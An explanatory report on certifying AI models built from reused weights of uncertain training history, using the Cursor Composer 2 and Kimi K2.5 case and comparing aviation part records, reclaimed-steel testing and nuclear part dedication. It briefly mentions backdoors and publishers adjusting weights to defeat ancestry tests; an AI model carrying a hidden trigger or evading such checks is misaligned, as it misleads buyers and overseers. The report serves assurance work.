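# Assurance for AI models built on reused weights of uncertain training history

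## Reused model weights and the missing training history

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer produces them by training the model on many examples, and they hold what the model has learned, according to a report on openly available weights by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. The largest models have more than a trillion weights. Training that many from scratch is expensive, so many developers start from weights that someone else has trained and adapt them for a particular job. The model that supplies the starting weights is the base model, and the adapted version is a derivative model.

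A buyer of a derivative model may want to know what data went into its base, who has altered the weights since, and whether anybody tampered with them. The buyer cannot settle these questions from the weights alone, because a weight file contains numbers but no record of how they were produced. Any account of the training is in separate documents, which the publisher may not have written. The practical problem is to determine what anyone can still certify about such a model, and on what evidence.

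### Ways of making a derivative model

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. The developer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Continued pretraining uses the same procedure on a much larger dataset. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

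An adapter, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a small set of new weights to a model and leaves the base weights unchanged. For a block W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million), the developer trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096). Their product has the same shape as W, and the model runs on W + BA. B and A together contain 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as W. Publishers can share an adapter as a separate file, in which case the user has two histories to trace, one for the adapter and one for the base.

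Merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, with no training at all. A common recipe takes fine-tunes of the same base, works out how far each has moved from it, and adds a weighted sum of those movements back to the base:

new weights = base + λ₁ × (fine-tune 1 − base) + λ₂ × (fine-tune 2 − base) + …

Each λ is a number that the person doing the merging chooses. For an imaginary model with three weights and two fine-tunes, A and B, with both λs at 0.5, the sum works out as follows:

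| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | −1.20 | 2.00 |
| Fine-tune A | 0.70 | −1.20 | 1.90 |
| Fine-tune B | 0.50 | −0.80 | 2.30 |
| A − base | 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 |
| B − base | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Merged model | 0.60 | −1.00 | 2.10 |

The two fine-tunes changed the third weight in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancelled. Someone who has only the base and merged models cannot tell this merge from a single fine-tune that changed the three weights by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. Real models have billions of weights to compare, which makes statistical tests of ancestry possible, but merging them loses the same kind of information.

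Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning removes some weights. NTIA points out that quantization, pruning and merging need no new data. This keeps them cheap, but it also leaves no dataset to document.

In distillation, the developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may have a different size and design, and its weights may start from random values. It can then learn much of the teacher's behaviour without sharing any of its weights, so comparing their weights could miss the connection.

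Developers chain together steps such as fine-tuning and quantization. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed the family tree of one IBM language model, Granite 3.1, and found 146 descendants across five generations. Of the base model's eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantized copies. IBM cannot recall these models if it finds a fault in the original. As NTIA notes, a developer who releases weights cannot later withdraw access to them, because anyone with a copy can share it.

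### Assurance, certification and two sources of doubt

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated property. The property has to be specific because different claims need different evidence. A buyer can have good grounds to believe that one model descends from another but none to believe that it contains no backdoor (a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present). In certification, a third party vouches for the property. This gives the buyer someone to hold responsible but creates no evidence, so a certifier with nothing to inspect can only repeat what the seller says.

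A model's history can be uncertain because of neglect or deceit. Cisco, a networking company that publishes a free tool for comparing models' weights, observes that organisations often download a model, fine-tune it and keep no clear record of what they changed. Publishers can also fake documentation, strip or alter metadata, or present a modified copy of someone else's model as "trained from scratch". Cisco adds that often nobody verifies such claims on public repositories.

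A certifier can rely less on a passed test when the training records were falsified than when they are merely missing. If they are merely missing, nobody prepared the model to pass, and the error rates that researchers measured on ordinary models are a fair guide. Someone who falsified the records may also know the test and have adjusted the weights to defeat it, in which case those error rates no longer apply. Both problems can occur in the same chain of reuse, and a careful company may log everything it did after downloading a model yet still, in good faith, pass on a false history of the base model.

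### The case of Composer 2

In March 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing software. In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor attributed the improvement over earlier versions to "our first continued pretraining run", which it said provided "a far stronger base" for reinforcement learning. Cursor named no outside model in the post, even after editing it to mention a technical report. A reader could easily have concluded that the starting weights were Cursor's own.

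Composer 2's weights came from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer using the name Fynn discovered this within hours by routing the Cursor application's network traffic through a local proxy and reading the requests. One request contained the model's internal identifier, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", which Fynn read as Kimi K2.5 plus reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

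Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, citing TechCrunch, quotes co-founder Aman Sanger as calling it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and said Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting firm, under an authorised commercial partnership. The licence allows commercial use, but VentureBeat said Cursor may have fallen short of its attribution terms by not mentioning Kimi at launch.

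Within days, Cursor published a fuller account in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The report names Kimi K2.5 as the base, gives its size (1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time) and explains that Cursor chose it based on internal tests of coding knowledge and on how cheaply it would run. It then describes continued pretraining, a short fine-tuning phase on targeted coding tasks, and large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions that updated the full set of weights. The added training raised the score on Cursor's own benchmark from 36.0 for the base to 61.3 for Composer 2. Cursor is much vaguer about the data, describing the pretraining material as a large mix dominated by code. Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi K2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI,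 lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

A Cursor employee said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute behind Composer 2. This is a fair answer to the charge that Cursor merely relabelled someone else's work, but it is a poor guide to what Composer 2 inherited, because the base model's behaviours don't necessarily fade in proportion to the compute spent on further training.

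A certifier should worry more about how the ancestry came out than about its omission. Cursor offers Composer 2 through its own product, so outsiders had no weight file to compare with Kimi's and relied on a text label that somebody had forgotten to change. The label was good evidence once Cursor and Moonshot had both confirmed it, but this method would have missed the link if the label had been changed, and a developer can set a false label as easily as a true one.

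### Six kinds of supply-chain information

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of where a model comes from into six kinds of information about its supply chain. The study is by Cisco and VAIL, a company that compares models by their behaviour. Composer 2 is an example of a model whose publisher has supplied some of these kinds of information more fully than others.

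| Kind of information | What it covers | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational attribution | Who develops, releases, licenses or distributes the model | Cursor named itself at launch; Moonshot's and Fireworks AI's roles emerged afterwards |
| Weight ancestry | The chain of base models, fine-tunes, merges, compression and formal distillation | Kimi K2.5, then Cursor's own training; public only after the interception |
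| Data sources | Where the training and evaluation data came from and what happened to it | General terms only |
| Influence of other models | Models that supplied synthetic data, labels, critiques or reward scores | Cursor reports training some added layers to imitate the model's own outputs |
| Operational control | Who hosts or updates the running system, or keeps technical authority over it | Cursor serves the model through its own product |
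| Observed behaviour | Measured similarities to other models | Cursor published benchmark scores, which measure skill rather than resemblance |

Chang and colleagues keep the word "provenance" for the second row, the true chain of derivation behind the trained weights. They count two models as linked only if one descends from the other through one or more steps of further training, formal distillation or mechanical change such as compression. A shared design, shared training data, a shared family name or similar behaviour is not enough. To accept a link, they want documentation that names the parent and the method, a check of the weight files themselves, or an authoritative outside analysis. Their treatment of distillation is somewhat arbitrary, because formal distillation from a teacher counts as ancestry but training on text that another model generated does not, although a student could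 presumably pick up habits either way. They deal with this by giving the influence of other models its own row.

Which row matters depends on what the buyer fears. If the buyer fears that a foreign company could read users' data or switch the service off, hosting and update rights matter, and the ancestry of the weights has little bearing. If the buyer fears inherited flaws, ancestry matters more than hosting or update rights. The publisher's nationality can then mislead, since some models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family descend from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen weights. Politicians have tended to start from the country of origin. Cursor told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. The committees' report appeared in November 2026.

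### How many public models have a known parent

Most of the available figures come from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, counted 2,942,466 public models there. Publishers added about 100,000 in 2022 and more than 1.1 million in 2025.

Nobody knows how many of these models are derivatives, because the count depends on what publishers choose to declare. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that in a somewhat smaller snapshot of 1,922,385 models, 29.6% had a tag for a base model and 7.1% had a tag for training datasets. The first figure is best treated as a rough minimum for the share of derivatives. The remaining 70% will include both models trained from scratch and derivatives whose publishers left out the tag, and the tags don't distinguish between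 them. The share of derivatives that name their base is also unknown, because calculating it would require a count of those that don't.

*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports a narrower measurement, based on 2,055 test cases, nearly all fine-tunes. With the structured tag removed, the text of the model card (the model's documentation page) mentioned the correct base in only 54.3% of cases, even though a base was on record for every case.

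Longer chains account for a small but not negligible share of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of downloads on Hugging Face to models at least two derivations from their origin.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 had a model card, but that the quality was highly uneven. Erfan and colleagues examined the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used a standard tool that turns each model's public information into a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model, and scores the list for completeness out of 100. The mean score was 54. Even that overstates how well the models are documented, because 20 of the points are for basic identifying fields, which the tool filled in every time. On the part of the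 score that covers model-card documentation, such as limitations and evaluation, the mean was about 20%. About 39% of the models listed any dataset, and a quarter listed training settings. The tool also gives false entries full credit, because it checks only whether a field is filled in.

Model documentation gets worse with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that around 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. In about 15% of the parent–child pairs they examined, the child had a different licence from its parent. The new licence was frequently more permissive, and sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's licence terms.

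## Used aircraft parts, certified from their records

Airlines also buy parts that have passed through several owners, and an aircraft part, like a weight file, may show no sign of what happened to it earlier. Aviation regulators therefore require people to keep records and sign for their work. This system is much more developed than anything for AI models, so it gives a fair idea of how much a certifier can establish from records. It has also had a large, well-documented fraud.

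### The release certificate

After working on a used part, a workshop usually issues a release certificate that identifies the part, describes the work and is signed by whoever vouches for it. The US version is Form 8130-3 and the European one is EASA Form 1. A circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2025), allows repair stations, airlines and individually certificated mechanics to sign the US form. Mechanics are a recent addition, since an older set of FAA questions and answers excluded those working independently. The form is optional within the United States, but the law requires much of the same information in the maintenance record.

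The signer describes the work with one of a few standard terms:

| Term on the form | What the workshop did |
|---|---|
| Overhauled | Took the part apart, cleaned and inspected it, repaired it as necessary, then reassembled and tested it against the approved tolerances |
| Repaired | Fixed the defects, following an applicable standard |
| Inspected or tested | Examined or measured the part, by anything from a visual check to a bench test |
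| Modified | Altered the part to conform to an applicable standard |

A buyer should read the term carefully, because "inspected" may mean only that somebody looked at the part. The signer must also name the standard and give enough detail for an installer to judge whether the part is airworthy. By signing, the person or company takes responsibility for that one job having been done correctly, but doesn't vouch for the part's earlier history. The signer may know little about that history, because the FAA notes that repair stations frequently work on components that arrive without their maintenance records.

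The rules let an owner disregard an engine's history in one case, when the manufacturer or an agency it has approved rebuilds the engine. The owner may then start a new record at zero hours. The rebuilder must sign a statement giving the date and listing certain changes. The FAA reserves the word "rebuilt" for prescribed work, and warns owners not to assume that "remanufactured" or "reconditioned" means the same thing.

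Even when a part has a release certificate, the installer must decide whether it is the right part for that aircraft, conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. ASA's *Back-to-Birth Traceability is STILL NOT a Legal Requirement* (2019), a bulletin from a trade association of parts distributors, explains that US rules don't restrict the kinds of evidence an installer may use. A manufacturer's packaging or shipping ticket can show that a new part came from an approved source, but the installer must still check whether the part has been damaged since then.

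### Life-limited parts

For some parts, a good inspection cannot make up for a missing history. Operators must replace a life-limited part after a fixed number of hours or cycles (a cycle is usually one flight), or at another set limit, whatever its condition. The discs that hold an engine's turbine blades are a typical example, because every flight loads and unloads the metal, and fatigue can build up long before any damage is visible.

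Suppose a disc has a limit of 20,000 cycles and its record shows 12,000. The buyer is paying for the remaining 8,000. If the true figure is 19,000, the disc has only 1,000 left, but it may look exactly like one with 8,000 left.

US law focuses on the moment when a life-limited part comes off an aircraft and could be separated from its paperwork. The regulation, *Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts* (eCFR), requires whoever removes the part to control it in a way that deters anyone from installing it past its limit. They can keep a record of the part's life status (the hours or cycles it has used up), attach a tag, mark the part itself or store it separately. They can also mutilate it so badly that nobody could rework it to look airworthy. Anyone who sells an intact part must pass on the tag, mark or record with it. According to the Federal Register notice that introduced the rule,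 *Safe disposition of life limited aircraft parts* (2002), the purpose was to make sure that later installers know how much life remains.

### Records back to manufacture

US law does not require life-limited parts to have "back-to-birth" records, meaning an unbroken paper trail to the day of manufacture. Many people in the industry believe it does, and an article in the trade magazine AVM traces this belief to commercial practice, in which customers routinely ask for the full trail. *Guidance Material and Best Practices for Life-Limited Parts (LLPs) Traceability*, published by IATA, the airlines' trade association, includes a template for one.

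The FAA's lawyers rejected the supposed requirement for back-to-birth records in 1992 and again in *Determining Life Status of Life-Limited Parts* (2009), a letter answering a complaint that a local FAA office was demanding such records from Phoenix Heliparts. An operator has to show "with a sufficient degree of certainty" that the elapsed time is correct, and that its record-keeping system produces data accurate enough to explain the figure. The FAA expects to ask for a trail to the origin only when the operator's records are so incomplete that nobody could otherwise determine the elapsed time.

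The 2025 circular sounds stricter. For life-limited parts, it accepts "only the actual record, since new" and rules out two methods the FAA allows elsewhere. If an ordinary component's early records are unavailable from any source, the owner can count time from the last complete overhaul. An owner who has lost an airframe's records can research its past and make a notarized statement with a best estimate. The circular isn't binding, and it is compatible with the lawyers' letter if "record" means a reliable running total rather than every document behind that total. Even so, a buyer who wants to avoid an argument with an inspector has good reason to ask for all the documents.

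ASA argues against asking for more records than the law requires. It points out that paperwork is much easier to fake than parts, so back-to-birth records are a poor defence against counterfeits. In ASA-100, its own standard for distributors, ASA asks for records confirming life-limited status rather than a complete trail. ASA's members sell parts and have an interest in limiting paperwork, but the argument seems right, though incomplete. A longer trail does give a suspicious buyer more previous owners to contact, but this helps only if the buyer contacts them.

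The law can allow gaps in a part's history because engineers have reduced the most important part of that history to one number. Nobody has a comparable number for a model's training, where a small amount of bad data could matter more than everything else in the record.

### Reporting and tracing suspect parts

An unapproved part is one produced outside the routes the FAA accepts. If it was made or altered to pass as genuine, it is also counterfeit. The FAA's *Detecting and Reporting Suspected Unapproved Parts* (2016) advises buyers to be wary of prices or delivery times far below those of other sellers, apparently unlimited stock, and sellers who cannot supply supporting documents. When a part arrives, staff should compare its part and serial numbers with the order, look for altered markings and signs of earlier use, and check that it traces to an approved source.

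Anyone can report a suspect part to the FAA's hotline, anonymously if they wish. According to the FAA's *Suspected Unapproved Parts Program* (2016), headquarters reviews the report and, if it merits an investigation, copies it to federal law-enforcement agencies. The case then goes to the office that covers whoever last represented the part as approved. An inspector works backwards to find out who made or misrepresented the part, and must also establish how many other parts are affected, where they are and whether any are in service.

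FAA inspectors have no power to seize parts in these investigations. Owners have to remove or deactivate unapproved parts on their aircraft, and certificated companies must keep any unapproved parts in stock separate from usable ones. The inspector encourages sellers to notify everyone who received the parts. If the parts may have spread further, the FAA can publish a notice describing them. Most of these notices are advisory, but the FAA can issue a mandatory airworthiness directive if the parts create an unsafe condition.

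This tracing depends on paperwork surviving each sale. The FAA's sample notice describes an imaginary batch of engine brackets, some of which passed through various distributors and may no longer have documents identifying the real manufacturer.

### The AOG Technics fraud

From January 2019 to July 2023, a British parts trader called AOG Technics sold over 60,000 aircraft engine parts with forged release certificates. Most were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine, which powers Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. AOG's customers included airlines, repair companies and other parts suppliers.

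The UK's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted the case, and its *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* describes the scheme. AOG's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, ran it from a home office in Surrey, where he doctored genuine certificates on a computer. He also created false shipping memos so that AOG appeared to have bought its parts directly from manufacturers such as Safran. Customers received emails and documents signed in the names of sales and quality managers who didn't exist.

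The fraud ended in 2023, when an airline asked Safran whether an AOG part was authentic. Safran found that the certificate was fake and alerted the authorities. Regulators in the UK, the US and the EU then issued safety alerts covering all AOG parts, and airlines in the UK and elsewhere grounded planes. The Serious Fraud Office estimates that airlines, including American Airlines and Ethiopian Airlines, and manufacturers lost over £39.3 million, nearly six times the £6.9 million value of the parts.

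In December 2025, Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading. Southwark Crown Court sentenced Zamora to four years and eight months on 23 February 2026. Portuguese authorities were still running their own investigation at the time of the plea, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures conviction in international aircraft fraud* (2025).

The ordinary check on delivery failed. Customers received a certificate adapted from a real one, with other documents that appeared to support it, and enough of them accepted the package to keep AOG in business for more than four years. Reading the documents more closely might have exposed a careless forgery but could not have exposed a good one, because the supporting documents came from the same forger.

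The check that worked was asking Safran, because Safran knew which documents it had issued. Other customers could have asked the same question years earlier. The FAA advises issuers of its own form to keep a copy so that the original data can be verified later, but the copy helps only if buyers ask the issuer.

Requiring back-to-birth records for life-limited parts would probably have made little difference. AOG's parts were worth about £115 each on average, so many were presumably small items without serial numbers. ASA says back-to-birth records have never been the norm for cheap, expendable parts, and that it would be hard to prove which documents belonged to which part.

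The Serious Fraud Office doesn't report that any of the parts failed, and some may have been sound. But once Safran exposed the forgery, operators had no good reason to trust anything else from AOG. Much of the cost came from losing reliable evidence of the parts' condition, whatever that condition was.

### Reforms and their progress

The Aviation Supply Chain Integrity Coalition, whose founding members include Airbus, Boeing, Safran, GE Aerospace and several airlines, published 13 recommendations in autumn 2024. It intended five of them to be completed within two years. These cover accrediting suppliers, verifying documents and tracing parts.

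The Aviation Supply Chain Integrity Coalition's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025) gives survey results from about a year into that period. Of the companies that responded, 90% were using suppliers that met voluntary accreditation standards, and nearly 90% had strengthened their training or were doing so. About 70% had begun moving toward digital release certificates and other digital document checks, and the remaining 30% said they intended to.

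These figures probably make the industry look better than it is. The respondents were coalition members and other companies willing to answer, and companies taking action to move toward digital certificates may still be far from using them. Accreditation could have helped with AOG, since a visiting auditor would presumably have noticed the missing quality managers. But accreditation is voluntary, and a buyer in a hurry can still use a supplier without it.

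GE Aerospace plans to give its repair shops a tool that verifies the identity, employment and authority of the person who signed a certificate. The tool should catch an invented signatory but might miss a doctored certificate that still bears a real employee's name. To detect that, the buyer needs to compare the certificate's contents with the issuer's copy. GE has separately been using AI to check that the entries on its maintenance paperwork match other records, which is closer to what was needed in the AOG case.

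The FAA now lets manufacturers add watermarks, QR codes and holographic stickers to their release certificates. These may make it harder to alter a certificate, but they are optional, so a buyer can't treat a certificate as suspect just because it lacks them.

### Conditions for relying on records

A record is useful only if the buyer can verify that it is authentic, which requires evidence the seller does not control. For aircraft parts, that evidence can be the issuer's own copy of the certificate. A publisher's digital signature on a model file could similarly prove who signed the file, but not whether their account of the training was true.

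The people who sign the records also need something to lose. A regulator can use a repair station's certificate number to identify who is responsible for a false entry, and the business can lose its licence over it. Anyone can upload a derivative model under a username, without a licence and perhaps without giving a real name.

Finally, somebody must be able to find the installed parts when a certificate turns out to be false. Regulators could warn operators about AOG because they already knew who the operators were, and the operators had maintenance records to search. Even so, the search was disruptive and expensive. The publisher of a faulty base model can post a warning, but has no list of everyone running a copy or a derivative. For many existing models, it is also too late to create the missing training records, so a certifier has to rely on testing the model itself, as some other industries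 do with their products.

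## Steel, nuclear spares and software, certified without records

Structural steel salvaged from old buildings seldom has its original paperwork. Pimentel, Girão-Coelho and colleagues (2020), in *Quality verification protocol*, put the long-term gap between UK prices for new structural steel and scrap at over £300 a tonne, so a dealer who can sell an old beam for reuse has good reason not to melt it down. The difficulty is getting the beam approved for use. Sarfarazi, Fulgione and Fabbrocino (2026) observe that approval depends on the quality of the evidence and the handling of uncertainty, as well as the steel's strength.

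### The PROGRESS protocol for reclaimed steel

Pimentel and colleagues wrote their protocol for PROGRESS, an EU-funded project on reusing steel buildings. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Before demolition, an engineer collects drawings, mill certificates and any record of fires, earthquakes or alterations. The engineer can also ask the owner, the original builders and even the neighbours.
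2. The engineer compares the drawings with the building. At the first inspection, this means checking 10% of the structural details if detailed drawings exist and 25% if they don't. Drawings that turn out not to match the building count as no drawings.
3. After a fuller inspection, workers dismantle the building and give each reusable member (a beam, column or brace) its own label.
4. The stockholder, a dealer who buys and resells the steel, checks every member for damage, corrosion and straightness, sorts the members into groups and arranges any tests.
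5. The stockholder sells the steel with a declaration that separates the properties established by tests from those merely assumed.
6. The engineer for the new building uses the declared properties, usually with an extra margin against buckling.

The amount of testing depends on the class of steel. Class A steel still has its material documents. Class B steel has none, and the stockholder makes up for this with a full set of tests. Class C steel has no documents and is not tested for strength, so the engineer assumes it is weak.

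| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material documents | Available | Missing | Missing |
| Non-destructive tests | Optional, on 10% of members and at least three per group | Every member | None |
| Destructive tests per group | None | One, or three for consequence class 3 | None |
| Extra safety factor for buckling | 1.00 if never erected, otherwise 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Extra safety factor for other strength checks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
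| Permitted consequence classes | 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 (2 and 3 not recommended) |
| CE marking (the EU conformity mark) | Yes | Yes | No |

The consequence classes come from the European structural design code, which sorts buildings by how much harm a collapse would do. Class 1 covers buildings where the risk to life is low, such as barns, and class 3 covers buildings where it is high. The code's reliability targets for the three classes correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 2,000, 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 120,000 over 50 years. Pimentel and colleagues caution that these figures are notional and may not match real failure rates.

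The factor of 1.15 is a margin against buckling, in which a member under compression bows sideways. If the usual calculation gives a column a capacity of 1,000 kilonewtons, the engineer counts on only 870. Pimentel and colleagues add this margin because a member that passes every dimensional check may still have small imperfections, and because a stockholder's checks are likely to be less reliable than those at a modern steel mill. They drop it for steel that stays in place, since nobody has dismantled, transported and re-erected it.

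Class A steel needs the same margin once it has been erected and dismantled, however good its documents. A mill certificate describes the steel as it left the mill, much as an aircraft release certificate covers one job rather than the part's whole life.

For Class C, the engineer assumes a yield strength (the stress at which steel begins to deform permanently) of 235 N/mm². This is the nominal value for S235, the lowest of the usual structural grades. If the steel is really S355, the engineer leaves about a third of its strength unused. The assumption is cautious only because people know roughly how weak structural steel made after 1970 is likely to be.

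### Why one sample can represent a group

Destructive tests cost money and use up steel, so stockholders want to do as few as possible, and they can do fewer by testing in groups. The members of a group must come from the same building, have the same section size, structural function and detailing, and together weigh no more than 20 tonnes. Eight identical roof beams from one warehouse could form a group, but four of them could not be grouped with four similar beams from the warehouse next door.

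The stockholder first measures the hardness of every member by pressing a hard point into the surface and measuring the dent. Harder steel tends to be stronger. *Recommendations for Reuse of Steel Products* (2025), a guide from the European steelwork association ECCS that updates the PROGRESS advice, says the stockholder should remove any member whose hardness, carbon content or manganese content differs from the group average by more than 10%. A laboratory then cuts a sample from one of the remaining members and pulls it until it breaks.

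That single result can represent the group because the members probably came from the same order of steel, and the hardness tests should have exposed any that differed. Engineers also know from mill data how much the strength of each grade varies. New S275 steel has a nominal yield strength of 275 N/mm², but its actual strength averages about 343, and 95% of it exceeds 313. The sample therefore has to reach 313 for the stockholder to declare the group as S275. The engineer then designs with 275 rather than the strength the laboratory measured.

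Consequence class 3 requires at least three destructive tests and a statistical estimate of the strength that 95% of the group should exceed:

estimated strength = mean − k × standard deviation

The value of k depends on how many samples the laboratory tests and on what engineers already know about the variation. For three samples, k is 1.89 if they know the variation from earlier data, and 3.37 if they have to estimate it from the samples alone. With a mean of 340 N/mm² and a standard deviation of 19 N/mm², the estimate is 304 N/mm² in the first case and 276 N/mm² in the second. Engineers who already know how this kind of steel normally varies can therefore rely on about 10% more strength from the same tests.

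Grouping also requires some knowledge of where the steel came from. ECCS has replaced Classes A, B and C with four testing protocols from a 2024 European technical specification, CEN/TS 1090-201. Under this specification, a component's origin counts as known only if the stockholder knows at least the location of the building, the year of construction and what the component did there. Without these facts, the stockholder cannot group the steel and must take a destructive sample from every piece. Thirty beams might need one such test if their origin is known and 30 if it isn't. For barns and other structures where safety isn't critical, ECCS allows an alternative to testing, which is to assume the weakest grade in use at the time.

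### Histories that testing cannot make acceptable

Some steel falls outside the PROGRESS protocol whatever its test results. Pimentel and colleagues exclude steel from before 1970 and members that have been through a fire, deformed permanently under load or lost significant thickness to corrosion. They also exclude steel that has been subject to fatigue from repeated loading, which rules out beams from bridges.

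A strength test may not be enough, because it can miss fatigue. A small crack can weaken one part of a beam while the rest keeps its normal hardness and strength. ECCS advises taking samples from lightly stressed areas to avoid weakening the member, but these are presumably the areas least likely to have cracked. It also warns that visual inspection won't reveal fine cracks or cracks below the surface. Ultrasonic equipment can find hidden cracks, but a beam with no detectable crack may still have used up much of its fatigue life, as can happen with turbine discs in aircraft engines.

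The 1970 cut-off, by contrast, exists because the European design rules draw on tests of steel between 1969 and 1989, so engineers can't assume that older steel varies in the same way. More samples can fill this gap, and the 2024 specification accepts pre-1970 steel of known origin if the stockholder does at least three destructive tests per group and analyses the results statistically. The specification still excludes fatigue loading, and BSI, the UK standards body, gives its scope as structures under steady or slowly changing loads.

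The exclusions work only if somebody knows the building's history. Class B steel no longer has its mill certificate, but an engineer has usually seen it in place, asked about its past and looked for signs of fire or overloading. A dishonest dealer who passed off old bridge beams as warehouse beams could well get them through the hardness and strength tests.

### Evidence that tested steel matches new steel

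*Calibration of predictive formulations and key mechanical properties of reclaimed structural steel* (Kingsley, Savino and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reclaimed steel needs larger safety factors than new steel. It used test reports on 182 members from UK buildings, supplied by the dealer Cleveland Steel and Tubes. Laboratories had broken a sample from every member and had tested the impact toughness of 175 members, the chemical composition of 175 and the hardness of 60.

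Kingsley and colleagues graded each member under two schemes. The "nominal" scheme required a yield strength of about 355 N/mm² for S355. The "restricted" scheme required 391 N/mm², the higher minimum that stockholders use when one sample represents a group. Ultimate strength, the greatest stress the steel withstands before it breaks, had to meet similar thresholds.

For each grade, they then estimated a design strength so low that only about 0.12% of members would fall below it. The safety factor is the grade's nominal strength divided by this design strength. For the yield strength of S355 under the restricted scheme, the mean was 422.9 and the standard deviation 22.5:

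design strength = 422.9 − 3.04 × 22.5 = 354.5

safety factor = 355 ÷ 354.5 = 1.00

European rules use a factor of 1.00 for the same purpose with new steel. The other results were as follows:

| Grade and property | Factor under nominal scheme | Factor under restricted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| S355, yield strength | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| S355, ultimate strength | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| S275, yield strength | 1.11 | 0.97 |
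| S275, ultimate strength | 0.97 | 0.95 |

With the stricter pass mark, reclaimed steel needed no more allowance for material strength than new steel, but the number of members that qualified for the higher grade, S355, fell from 136 to 92.

This is encouraging, but the data came from one dealer, who probably rejected damaged steel before paying for tests. The dealer gave no details of the original buildings, and Kingsley and colleagues assumed from informal conversations that the steel dated from after 1970. One of the authors works for the dealer. They recommend repeating the analysis with more data. They didn't test whether the extra buckling factor is necessary.

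They also hope that hardness tests can replace some destructive ones, which would help dealers who sell members individually. Their results support this only moderately. Hardness accounted for 43% of the variation in yield strength, and when they applied the formulas in current guidance to 58 members, 6 received too high a grade under the restricted scheme. An engineer might accept that error rate for a preliminary design, but it is a good reason to keep testing samples destructively before anyone relies on the steel.

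### Commercial-grade dedication in nuclear plants

In US nuclear plants, a part with a safety function normally comes from a supplier whose quality programme meets Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requirements. If no such supplier offers the part, the plant may be able to buy an ordinary commercial one and "dedicate" it. According to the NRC's *Commercial-Grade Dedication*, the purchaser or a third party identifies the part's critical characteristics and verifies them by inspection, testing or analysis. The NRC then deems the part equivalent to one made under a nuclear quality programme.

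A critical characteristic is a property that a part needs to perform its safety function. For a relay that starts an emergency pump, these might include the voltage at which it switches, the current it can carry and its ability to work during an earthquake, but not the colour of its case. Choosing which properties to list is the hardest step, because a buyer who leaves out an important one may never test it. According to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, the company doing the dedication sometimes has the full design information, but in other cases the part is a "black box" that the company has to investigate through research and reverse engineering.

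The buyer can verify a characteristic in four ways. With special tests and inspections, the buyer checks the items after delivery. In a commercial-grade survey, the buyer visits the supplier and checks that its quality controls cover the characteristic. In source verification, the buyer's inspector watches the supplier make or test the actual items. The buyer can also use the past performance of the supplier or the item, although the NRC is wary of relying on this alone. A good record is weak evidence if the manufacturer has since changed the design or materials.

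According to the *Procurement Engineering Task Team FAQ* from EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, how thoroughly the buyer checks depends on the likelihood and consequences of a failure. The buyer must document the reasoning.

Dedication is separate from qualification, which shows that a design can survive conditions such as heat or an earthquake. A laboratory might qualify a type of relay by shaking one on a test table. Dedication gives the buyer reasonable assurance that the particular relay they received will do its job, partly by checking that it has the properties the qualification depended on. The NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2017) repeats EPRI's warning that using one process for both can leave equipment inadequately qualified or add unnecessary requirements.

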